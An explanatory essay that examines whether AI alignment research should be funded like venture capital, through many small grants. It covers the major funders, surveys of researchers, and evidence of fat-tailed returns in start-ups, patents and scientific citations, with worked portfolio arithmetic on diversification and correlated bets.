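# Fat-tailed payoffs in alignment research and the venture-capital model of funding

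## What is the venture-capital model, and why apply it to alignment research?

A venture-capital fund buys stakes in many young companies, loses money on most of them and makes its profit from the few that grow very large. Some philanthropists give money on the same principle, and some funders and researchers in AI alignment want to fund their field the same way. They expect a few breakthroughs to account for most of the value of alignment research, and they think nobody can predict which ideas will lead to them. So they want funders to pay for many small attempts, including ones based on an unusual view of the problem, and to expect most of them to fail.

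### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a February 2026 announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. The institute worries that methods that work on present models may stop working as systems become more capable and act more on their own.

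Researchers disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. A *framing* is a way of stating what the problem is and how it divides into parts, and an *agenda* is a research programme that follows from a framing. Much of the everyday work at AI companies treats alignment as a matter of behaviour. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers who build "model organisms" treat alignment as an experimental science. They create small, controlled settings in which a real model misbehaves, then measure which remedies work, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, thinks much of the danger comes from agency. It is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group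 around the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris starts from incentives, and studies which rules, and which choices about what a system remembers or forgets, would improve its behaviour.

Each framing has its own test of success. If the problem is how models behave, a method that lowers a chatbot's rate of harmful answers is progress. That method may be irrelevant to someone who thinks a capable agent could behave well until it had a reason not to. A grant for alignment research is therefore a bet on a statement of the problem as well as on a method, and there are many statements to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* arranges about 800 links into a map of the agendas, and its compilers also track work that did not succeed.

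AI companies do a large part of this research themselves. Outside them, the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from the grant platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November 2026, Coefficient gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 across 232 grants, a little over 70 per cent of the total Manifund counts for that year. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, moved $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, moved $35 million. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave the field nothing in 2025. These totals are rough, count some money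 twice, and also include policy work and training programmes.

The British institute's Alignment Project is a much smaller fund that supports only alignment research. It holds £27 million from governments, foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied to its first round, and the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

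### How a venture fund works

Institutions and wealthy families commit money to a venture fund for a fixed term, typically about ten years, and the partners who run it spend the first few years buying shares in very new companies. A first investment (called "pre-seed" or "seed") pays for a year or two in which the founders try to show progress, such as a working product, returning customers or growing sales. The partners hold back a large part of the fund for follow-on investments, which they make knowing how each company has fared since the last round. Most companies stall or fold, and the fund stops investing in them and puts much larger sums into the few that grow.

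An imaginary $100 million fund puts $1 million into each of forty companies, and later $10 million more into each of the six that have grown. If its stake in one of the six ends up worth $300 million and the other thirty-nine companies return nothing, the fund still triples its money before fees. The fund can lose no more on any one company than it put in, because the law does not make shareholders pay a failed company's debts.

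The fund does well in this example because one very large success pays for everything else, and because the partners had enough information by the second round to include that company among their six. The forty initial cheques partly paid for that information.

Real portfolios can be as lopsided as the imaginary one. In *Black Swan Farming*, the investor Paul Graham (2012) wrote that the companies his start-up programme Y Combinator had funded were worth around $10 billion in total, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of it. He added that the best ideas look bad at first. Plenty of people are already working on any idea that everybody can see is good, so the unusual gains lie among ideas that most investors would turn down.

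### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to charity in his 2016 essay "Hits-Based Giving". Hits-based giving means accepting a high chance of failure on each grant in pursuit of a few hits, which are grants valuable enough to make up for many failures. Karnofsky was willing to fund work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure.

Karnofsky started from expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on one of two grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The risky grant's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths averted, the same as the safe one's, and Karnofsky regarded the two as equally promising. A funder who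 reasons this way doesn't favour risk for its own sake, and would choose the risky grant if its chance of success were 11 per cent but the safe one if it were 9.

Expected value alone therefore gives no reason to favour long shots. Karnofsky's reasons came from the history of philanthropy and from the freedom of philanthropists, who don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to voters, and who can wait decades for results. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which many credit with saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on legal causes without being able to predict success, and eventually changed the legal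 profession. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, adds the March of Dimes, a charity that backed Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine when scientists were sceptical.

These cases show that enormous philanthropic successes exist. They are little evidence of how often long shots succeed, because Karnofsky chose them for the size of their effect and did not compare them with similar grants that failed. One success on the scale of the Green Revolution would make up for a hundred failures, and perhaps ten thousand, but a funder still has to find it.

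Karnofsky then listed demands that a funder seeking hits should drop. One is strong evidence, which takes sustained work and money to produce, so an idea that has it has usually found other backers. Another is a high probability of success, since only strong evidence could justify that estimate. The funder should not defer to expert opinion either, although Karnofsky wanted his staff to know what the experts thought and took it as a bad sign if none of them agreed. He would also accept public controversy, grants that staff could not fully defend in writing, and advice from friends who shared his outlook, despite the danger of an echo chamber.

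Karnofsky's working rules call for choosing grants carefully rather than scattering money. He wanted staff to gain a deep understanding of a field and its people, or to build a relationship of trust with someone who had it. He wanted as few people as possible to set strategy and make decisions, because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but are seldom extraordinary. He preferred funding strong leaders, with few or no conditions, to funding unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder liked. The ideal grant in the essay is one that a trusted staff member with deep knowledge is very excited about, for a person whose approach few others appreciate. When Karnofsky asked about possible failures, the staff member's answers would show they had already considered them. Open Philanthropy later described heavy delegation to trusted individuals as the ideal arrangement for hits-based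 giving.

Karnofsky thought that hits are rare and probably hard to predict, but that some risky projects are much more promising than others and deep knowledge helps to tell them apart. Someone who wants to spread money over many small bets assumes that hits are harder to predict than Karnofsky thought. If a well-informed grantmaker can identify the more promising projects, a few large bets on that person's judgement may do better than a hundred small ones.

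The present policy is more cautious than the essay. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and acknowledges that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides, so uncertainty may be a reason to choose the safer grant. It looks for people with strong track records. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals, and turns down a project if its staff are not sure what success would look like. That last rule is hard to apply to new framings in alignment, where the researcher is often still trying to work out what success means.

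Coefficient's funding of housing reform shows how feedback can guide larger grants. It was the first major funder of the American movement to relax zoning rules and build more housing, and it gave more as the early activists proved unexpectedly credible and influential. Some of its other bets have not yet succeeded. Its money for gene drives, a genetic technique for suppressing malarial mosquitoes, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it also supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but the authorities never approved most of the proposed funding.

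### The argument for alignment

The case for applying the venture-capital model to alignment begins with doubt about the existing agendas. AE Studio, a company whose research team works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and published the results in May 2024 as *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In general, they did not believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work), or that the current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. However, they were more hopeful of significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be.

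AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had worked in the field for two years or more, though 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The sample gives a fair picture of a young community in early 2024 but is a weaker guide to what the most experienced researchers thought.

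AE Studio, which was open about its enthusiasm for neglected approaches, concluded that funders should back them. The answers only partly support that conclusion. The same respondents were most excited about evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), and least excited about theoretical work, the category into which AE Studio expected its own approaches to fall. Even if the best ideas look bad at first, as an admirer of Graham would argue, so do most bad ones. A researcher's doubt about the popular agendas is also no evidence that any particular unpopular one is better.

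According to AE Studio's website, under 10 per cent of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before AGI arrives. The figure comes from the 2024 survey, so it reflects what those volunteers thought of the methods of that time, and AI has changed a great deal since.

Nobody appears to have repeated the question. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, because the field was considerably uncertain about which directions reduce risk most for a given effort. It warned that without such guidance funders may drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing paradigms. It compared the areas with one another, which leaves open whether all of them together would be enough.

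The nearest thing to an update is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which collected answers from 59 people in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. In memos written for the event, participants disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought the problem could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others considered current models meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would be dangerous in more capable models. Asked to name up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Commenters objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle, and one guessed that this circle represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

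Participants broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. If they are right, funding a hundred projects may not produce a hundred good attempts.

AE Studio wants to take "many shots on goal" because the space of possible research directions is vast and mostly unexplored, while money and talent gather around a handful of agendas. It argues that any single idea will probably fail, but that trying many greatly raises the odds that one succeeds, and that engineers and computing power let researchers quickly identify the sound ones. According to Business Today, OpenAI gave a related reason for its grant to the Alignment Project, saying that fundamental breakthroughs may change the shape of the alignment problem, so it is worth supporting research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale. OpenAI's reason supports funding a variety of research, but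 it doesn't establish that many small grants are the best way to get that variety.

Written out in full, the venture argument has five premises.

1. **Returns are fat-tailed.** Extreme successes are common enough, and large enough, to make up much of the total value of alignment research. Missing one of them costs more than paying for a long run of failures.
2. **Nobody can reliably pick the winners beforehand.** A funder who could do so would pay for the winners and have no use for the other bets.
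3. **A small stake is enough for an idea to show promise.** If an idea needed ten years and a large laboratory before anyone could judge it, a funder could afford only a few attempts.
4. **A failed bet costs no more than the stake.** The funder can then ignore how badly a project fails and count only how often.
5. **The funder can recognise the promising ideas and back them.** Without this the small grants stay small, and a good idea may die for want of a second one.

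The argument requires that the funder cannot recognise a good idea before the first grant but can soon afterwards. Both can be true if the first grant produces new information. Suppose exactly one of twenty ideas is sound, a first grant costs $0.5 million, and full development costs another $10 million. If the first grants reveal the sound idea, the funder spends $10 million on twenty first grants and $10 million on developing that idea. If they reveal nothing, the funder spending the same $20 million has to pick the idea to develop at random, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Developing all twenty to be sure of including the sound one would cost $210 million, including the first grants. If an expert could have identified the sound idea at the outset, $10.5 million would have been enough and the other nineteen grants would have been wasted.

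Venture investors learn from the market, but slowly. Nautilus' *The Marvelous Bad Ideas That Are Worth Billions* reports Graham's view that winners take years to emerge and that a company's appeal to investors does not predict its future. If he is right, the price other investors offer in the next round is poor evidence of a company's prospects. Sales are better evidence, because customers pay for the product whatever others think of the idea.

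Alignment funders have begun to borrow venture capital's funding stages. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety organisations that opened in September 2026, offers three stages, which Manifund lists as pre-seed ($200,000 to $2 million), seed ($2 million to $20 million) and "scale" ($20 million to more than $200 million). The Alignment Project has no similar stages in view. UK AISI first said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although it expects to run other academic grants. The project's 60 grantees may have to look elsewhere for a second grant.

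Funders of alignment research can judge a project by evidence such as a paper, an experiment on a current model, or the researcher's reputation among colleagues. They would most like to know whether the method works on a system more capable than any that exists, but no grantee can run that test before the money runs out.

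## How fat are the tails of research returns?

The first premise of the venture argument is that a few results account for much of the value of alignment research. A funder would plan very differently if "a few" meant one result in ten than if it meant one in ten thousand. Researchers have measured how concentrated value is among start-ups, patents and scientific papers, but not in alignment research.

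### Fat tails, power laws and lognormals

Some quantities cluster around a typical value. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of height. A typical adult American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme heights differ from that by a factor of only about two. City populations vary far more. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but that average is a poor guide to where Americans live, because a significant fraction of them live in a few enormous cities. City sizes have a *fat tail*, which means extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total.

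The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the *power law*, or Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible value, the chance that a value exceeds x is

(m/x)^α

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. At α = 2, a quarter as many values lie above 200 as above 100, and at α = 1, half as many do. For each α, the ratio is the same between 100,000 and 200,000. In most real data the rule holds only above some minimum.

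Many papers quote a different exponent, which describes how many values lie near x rather than above it. This exponent is larger than the tail index by 1, so a reader who mistakes it for the tail index will think the tail is much thinner than it is. The figures below are tail indices, converted where necessary.

The tail index determines how much of the total the largest values hold. In a Pareto distribution, a fraction p of all results lie above the threshold m × p^(−1/α), and the results above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Since every result lies above m, the average of all of them is m × α/(α − 1). Multiplying the size of the top group by its average, then dividing by the average of everything, gives

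share of the total held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

for any α above 1.

| Tail index α | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46.4% | 21.5% |
| 1.3 | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| 1.1 | 81.1% | 65.8% |

The rule that 20 per cent of causes produce 80 per cent of effects corresponds to an α of about 1.16. The same inequality holds within the top group. At α = 1.5, the top 1 per cent hold 21.5 per cent of the total, and the top 1 per cent of that group hold 21.5 per cent of the group's share.

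A *lognormal* distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. The logarithm of the value follows the ordinary bell curve, and the standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures how unequal the values are. A lognormal can be extremely unequal, but its tail is thinner than a power law's because the chance of a further doubling falls as the value grows.

### Why past averages mislead

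If research returns have a fat tail, the average return on a funder's last hundred grants can be a very poor estimate of the value of the next one.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite when α is 2 or less. The mean still exists as long as α is above 1, but the average of a sample approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error takes a sample four times as large when the variance is finite, eight times as large at α = 1.5, and about twenty times as large at α = 1.3. Most samples contain no giant result, so their averages are too low, while the few that do contain one have averages that are far too high.

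When α is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. If the minimum result is 1, the largest of n results is typically about n^(1/α). At α = 0.8, the largest of 100 results is about 316, which adds about 3 to the average. The largest of 10,000 results is about 100,000, which adds 10. The average keeps rising as data come in, so a funder who had made 100 grants could not learn from them what the next 10,000 would be worth. Real payoffs are finite, but averages can behave this way over the whole range that a funder sees.

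### Start-ups

Venture capital has the largest records. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports an analysis by the investment firm Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Investors got back less than they put in on 65 per cent of financings, at least five times their money on 10 per cent, and at least ten times on 4 per cent.

Levine, a venture investor, was used to the rule of thumb that a third of companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. Using Correlation's figures, he calculated that a $100 million fund with twenty average investments would return about $206 million before fees, with nearly half of that coming from an average of 0.8 companies. Correlation counted financings, so a company that raised money four times appears four times.

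When Correlation repeated the exercise, it found little change. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reported that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade had lost money and under 4 per cent had returned tenfold. The share of dollars that lost money was lower, at about 51 per cent, according to Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*.

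Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, shared an older record of just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. Evans writes in *In praise of failure* that about half lost money, and that the 6 per cent that returned at least tenfold produced 60 per cent of all returns. The best funds lost money on more of their deals than other funds did.

Correlation's figures allow a rough estimate of the tail index, α. Under a power law, doubling the threshold divides the number of results above it by 2^α. Ten per cent of financings returned at least fivefold and 4 per cent at least tenfold, so 2^α is 2.5 and α is about 1.3. Because the percentages are rounded, α could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.

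Abe Othman, a researcher at the start-up investment platform AngelList, got the same figure from a careful statistical fit in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (2020). He took 1,808 investments made through the platform before a company's Series C, a fairly late funding round. He fitted a power law to the ones that had gained value, because the losing investments do not appear to follow one. His exponent of about 2.3 corresponds to a tail index of 1.3, which means a finite average and an infinite variance.

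Many of those gains were unrealised and based on unaudited valuations, and AngelList sells the kind of broad portfolio that Othman's results favour. But those results agree with Correlation's data, so 1.3 is a reasonable working figure for venture returns.

Othman also drew random portfolios of ten from the 1,808 investments. Two thirds of the portfolios returned less than the overall average, while the best of 50,000 draws typically returned about 19 times the money invested. Judging by a single portfolio would therefore usually have made start-up investing look worse than it was.

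Othman has claimed a still fatter tail for the earliest investments. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), he concluded that seed investors would do best to back every credible deal, because missing the best one could cost them a theoretically infinite amount. He explained in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that winning seed investments follow a power law with an infinite mean, so the expected return rises with the number of investments. The pattern emerges only after a start-up's growth has had a little over five years to compound. AngelList also found that the average and median returns of investors on its platform rose with the number of companies they held, though investors who hold many companies may also differ in other ways.

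The claim applies only to "credible" seed deals, and Othman admitted in the interview that credibility is very hard to judge when a deal may consist of two people and a slide deck. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, explained that below a certain quality the prospects of start-ups fall faster than their prices, the tail gets thinner, and backing everything no longer pays. The mean is therefore infinite only if someone first removes the weak proposals.

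In the same article he looked at more than 6,000 first financings from 2015 to 2021 and found no relationship between a company's price and whether it returned tenfold. Investors would see that result even if they could partly recognise the better companies, because the founders of those companies charge more for their shares. Promising researchers don't usually cost a philanthropist more than unpromising ones, so a grantmaker with good judgement could keep an advantage that a venture investor would lose to a higher price.

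### Patents

Patents are closer to research than start-ups are, and their values are at least as unequal. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top tenth of entries in each dataset earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the total. Pareto distributions with those shares would have tail indices of about 1.5 and 1.03.

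Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, found a tail index between 3 and 5 when they measured patents by citations from later patents, and between about 0.6 and 1 when they used monetary measures such as owners' valuations or Harvard University's licence income. The monetary figures are less reliable, since owners may not know what a patent is worth, but the gap is so large that citation counts must miss much of the inequality in value. The top 1 per cent of patents have about 3 per cent of the total if the tail index is 4, and most of it if the index is just above 1.

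These values also include only what an invention earned for its owner, which can be far less than it was worth to everyone else.

### Scientific papers

Papers have no price, so people who study science count citations instead. Clauset and colleagues analysed the citations that papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. Their estimate corresponds to a tail index of 2.16, just high enough for a finite variance. Earlier estimates from the same data correspond to 1.9 and 1.5, which would make the variance infinite. Clauset and colleagues attributed these lower estimates to unreliable methods of fitting the curve.

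Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that citations followed nearly the same distribution in the fields they studied once each paper's count was divided by the average for its field and year. Before this adjustment, a paper with 100 citations was about fifty times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. The shared distribution is close to a lognormal with σ² = 1.3, in which the median paper gets about half the average number of citations and the top 1 per cent of papers get about 12 per cent of the total.

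*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), a later and larger check, found that many fields have fairly similar citation distributions but that there are quite a few exceptions. A funder should not assume that a new field such as alignment has the same spread as the others.

### Power law or lognormal?

Researchers disagree about whether a power law or a lognormal better describes such data because the two can look almost identical. On a chart with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, and a wide lognormal bends so gradually that a small sample of it looks straight too. Clauset and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. They fit a power law to the data above the cutoff where it fits best, generate many artificial data sets from that curve, and check whether the real data deviate from it more than the artificial ones do.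 If this doesn't rule out the power law, they compare it directly with alternatives such as the lognormal.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" applied the first part of the test to 24 data sets that people had conjectured to be power laws. Seven failed, including the intensities of Californian earthquakes and the fortunes of the richest Americans. Citations passed, but passing only means that a power law is possible. With 100 data points or fewer, the test could not reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal. This is a problem for alignment research, where nobody has a hundred results of known value.

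For start-ups, Othman found that a lognormal fitted the AngelList winners up to about a tenfold return but predicted too few larger returns. The best investment had returned over 100 times the money, which would be virtually impossible under the fitted lognormal. This is good evidence for a power law in venture returns, though few investments had returns large enough to distinguish it from a lognormal.

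The table shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. It compares a power law with Othman's tail index of 1.3 and a lognormal with σ of about 1.93. Both have the same average, and in both the top 1 per cent of results hold about 35 per cent of the value. Each figure is the share of all value that comes from results larger than the given multiple of the average.

| Results larger than | Power law | Lognormal |
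|---|---|---|
| 10 times the average | 32% | 41% |
| 100 times | 16% | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 times | 4% | 0.007% |

Which curve is right matters little to a funder who hopes for results worth ten or fifty times the average, but a great deal to one who defends a grant with a possible payoff larger than any on record. Under the power law, results more than 1,000 times the average account for a twelfth of all value, so they are worth some effort to find. Under the lognormal, a funder could ignore them and lose almost nothing. Funders can't tell from past results which curve is right, because few portfolios are large enough to contain even one result of that size. Clauset and colleagues give the same warning about earthquakes and meteor impacts, for which curves that fit past data equally well can give enormously different predictions about rare events.

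### Why research might produce fat tails

Research results may be skewed because the causes of success multiply. Suppose a project's value depends on five factors, such as the quality of the question, the skill of the team and the timing, and each factor is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the factors add up, the 32 possible projects range in value from 5 to 15, and the best one accounts for under 5 per cent of the total. If they multiply, the range is from 1 to 243, and the best one accounts for 24 per cent. With many such factors, the values approach a lognormal distribution. The researchers need not differ much from one another, since a project becomes highly valuable by being fairly good in every respect.

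*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated the same process over 1,000 careers of forty years. Everyone began with 10 units of capital, and talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.6. A lucky event doubled a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, and an unlucky one halved it. By the end, the 20 most successful people held 44 per cent of the capital. The richest had a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with less than 1 unit. The simulation shows that very unequal results are weak evidence of very unequal ability. It can't show that real careers work this way, because the doubling and halving are assumptions.

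Cumulative advantage is another explanation. Papers with many citations reach more readers, some of whom cite them. If a paper's chance of gaining its next citation is proportional to the number it already has, citation counts develop a power-law tail. Prominent laboratories attract money and strong students in a similar way. This can make recognition far more unequal than merit, because an early lead grows whether or not the paper deserved it.

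Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks applied both ideas to AI safety in their 2022 series of posts "Pragmatic AI Safety". They argued that a researcher's impact depends on factors that multiply, such as motivation, collaborators and computing power, so a near-zero value for any one can ruin the result. They cited preferential attachment, another name for cumulative advantage, as a reason early success matters so much. They also suggested working at the "edge of chaos", on problems that are still confused but that a researcher could bring into order.

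These reasons apply to almost any kind of research, so they make skewed results in alignment plausible, but they don't show how skewed those results are. Multiplication alone produces a lognormal distribution, which doesn't support the stronger claim that the rarest results dominate everything else.

### What carries over to alignment

Nobody has measured the value of alignment results, which depends partly on systems that do not exist yet. The case for fat tails in alignment therefore rests on analogy and on proxies that a funder can count in place of value.

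Citations are the easiest measure of research value to count, but Radicchi and colleagues warned that a citation often does not reflect the merit of the cited work, and that some papers go unnoticed for years before researchers recognise them as seminal. Such delays particularly affect work on the dangers of future systems, which might have few readers until those systems arrive. Much alignment research also appears in forum posts and company reports, which citation databases do not cover. Comparing its citation counts fairly with those of other work would require an average for its field, and it is unclear whether that field is machine learning as a whole or a much smaller community. If research behaves like patents, citations will also understate how unequal the true values of research are.

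Adoption by AI companies is more direct evidence, because a company that uses a method has tried it on a real system. But companies have commercial reasons to adopt methods that make today's products more useful or easier to control, and less reason to adopt ones that only matter for later models. They also don't disclose everything they use. Adoption may also exaggerate differences in value between methods. If a company chooses one of two nearly equal methods for its main model, only that method reaches the model's users.

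Expert opinion can't settle how fat the tails are, because most surveys, including AE Studio's, ask people to rate statements or research areas on a fixed scale. A scale that ends at five can't record that one result is a thousand times better than another.

A philanthropist should also count value differently from an investor. A venture investor keeps the full gain on a company even if a rival would have built the same product a year later. A funder whose grant produces an alignment method should count only the difference the grant made. If another team would have found the method a year later, the grant made it available one year sooner. Counting this way reduces the value of many apparent hits. It also favours unusual framings, because fewer teams are pursuing them and they might otherwise stay undiscovered for longer.

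Alignment results may also depend on one another more than start-ups do. Dropbox could succeed whether or not Airbnb did. If a safe system needs several things, such as a training method that works, a way to check that it worked and a company willing to use both, a breakthrough in one may be worth little while another is missing.

Finally, the value of an alignment result has a ceiling. If its value is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and that chance is 20 per cent, no result can be worth more than 20 percentage points, so the mean value cannot be infinite. A large success also leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Projects can still differ greatly in value. One that lowered the risk by 5 points would be worth 5,000 that each lowered it by a thousandth of a point.

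## Do fat tails by themselves justify many small bets?

Fat tails make the results of individual grants very uneven, but they don't by themselves determine whether a funder with a fixed budget should make, for example, a hundred small grants or ten large ones. That depends on how much a project gains from extra money, whether several successes are worth more than one, and what the funder can learn before and after paying.

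### When successes add up

If the total value of a set of grants is the sum of their individual values, the expected total from n equally promising grants is n times the expected value of one. This holds for any distribution with a finite mean, however fat its tail.

A funder with $20 million could make 100 grants of $200,000, each with a 2 per cent chance of a hit, or 10 grants of $2 million. The small grants produce two hits on average, and the large grants match that only if each has a 20 per cent chance. The funder should therefore prefer large grants if ten times the money makes a project more than ten times as likely to succeed, and small grants if the increase is less than tenfold. Making every hit a thousand times more valuable doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies the expected value of both options by a thousand.

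Counting hits is a simplification. Wilson (2010), in *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses*, complained that people in the start-up world imagined only two outcomes, a total bust or a win on the scale of Google. He wrote that anyone who believes this will want to be in every deal. He thought returns looked more like a power law, with many degrees of success. In the $20 million example, a hit can stand for any result above a chosen size.

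Fat tails do make the total more erratic. Most of the random ten-company portfolios that Othman drew returned less than the whole set of companies, and fees raised that share to about three quarters. Before fees, though, small portfolios earn the same on average as the whole set, because each company is equally likely to be drawn and a few very lucky portfolios make up for the many disappointing ones. Buying every company brings the typical result closer to the average without raising the average.

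Spreading money over many bets is valuable to an investor who will own one portfolio in a lifetime. A philanthropist who cares about the whole field has less reason to do it, since ten foundations making ten large bets each give the field a hundred bets. A foundation that supplies a fiftieth of the money can leave the spreading to others, but Coefficient Giving can't, because it supplies most of the philanthropic money.

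Four further conditions can favour many small bets: extra money does less and less for a project, the funder needs only one success, early results make it clear which projects deserve more money, and the funder can't tell good proposals from bad ones. The last isn't enough on its own, because if ten times the money buys ten times the chance of a hit, a funder with no judgement does equally well with a few large bets or many small ones.

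### When only the best result counts

Suppose one hit solves the problem and a second adds nothing. If each of 100 small grants has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3 per cent, so the funder has an 86.7 per cent chance of at least one hit. Ten large grants give the same chance if each succeeds with a probability of 18.3 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of ten small grants succeeds. This is a little less than ten times 2 per cent because ten small grants occasionally produce more than one hit, and the extra hits add nothing.

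So needing only one success barely moves the break-even point. It moves much more when successes differ in size and the funder keeps only the largest.

Under a power law with tail index α and minimum m, n results include n × (m/x)^α above x on average. Setting that number to 1 gives the size that about one result in the whole portfolio will exceed:

x = m × n^(1/α)

The best of n results is typically about this large. Its expected value is higher because the best result is occasionally enormous, but that expected value grows with n at almost exactly the same rate for any α above 1. The table compares the expected best result under two power laws and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, all with an average result of 100.

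| Number of results | Bell curve | Power law, α = 2 | Power law, α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131 | 284 | 540 |
| 100 | 150 | 887 | 3,150 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 2,800 | 18,500 |

Under the bell curve, going from 10 attempts to 100 improves the best result by only 15 per cent. Under a power law with α = 1.3, the working figure for venture returns, the best result becomes 5.8 times as large.

With a fixed budget, however, each of the 100 attempts gets a tenth of the money that each of ten large grants would provide. At α = 1.3, the large grants still do better if ten times the money makes a project's results more than 5.8 times as valuable. That threshold falls to 3.1 times at α = 2 and to 1.15 times under the bell curve. A fatter tail therefore strengthens the case for many attempts when only the best result counts, but the ten large grants still do better if value rises in proportion to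 money.

As α falls towards 1, the required improvement approaches tenfold, the same as when values add up. The largest result then makes up so much of the total that adding the others hardly matters.

### Bets that fail together

The 86.7 per cent figure assumes that each grant succeeds or fails independently of the others. But research projects often share an assumption, and if it is false they all fail. For example, several alignment agendas might assume that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models, or that misbehaviour produced deliberately in a small model resembles misbehaviour that would arise by itself in a larger one.

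Suppose each of the 100 small grants rests on an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being true. The project has a 10 per cent chance of a hit if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each grant then has a 2 per cent chance overall, and the portfolio produces two hits on average, however the grants share assumptions. But the chance of at least one hit depends heavily on how many grants share each one. The last column of the table gives the effective n, the number of independent grants that would offer the same chance of at least one hit.

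| Assumptions behind the 100 grants | Chance of at least one hit | Effective n |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each grant | 86.7% | 100 |
| 20 assumptions, 5 grants on each | 81.9% | 85 |
| 10 assumptions, 10 grants on each | 75.2% | 69 |
| 5 assumptions, 20 grants on each | 61.9% | 48 |
| One assumption for all | 20% | 11 |

A funder who put all 100 grants into one framing would do no better than one who made ten large grants on unrelated assumptions, each with a 2.2 per cent chance of success. The large grants could waste almost all their extra money and still do as well as the small ones. Counting grants can therefore be a very misleading way to judge how diversified a portfolio is. Counting separate assumptions is a better guide, but it is harder because researchers may not notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.

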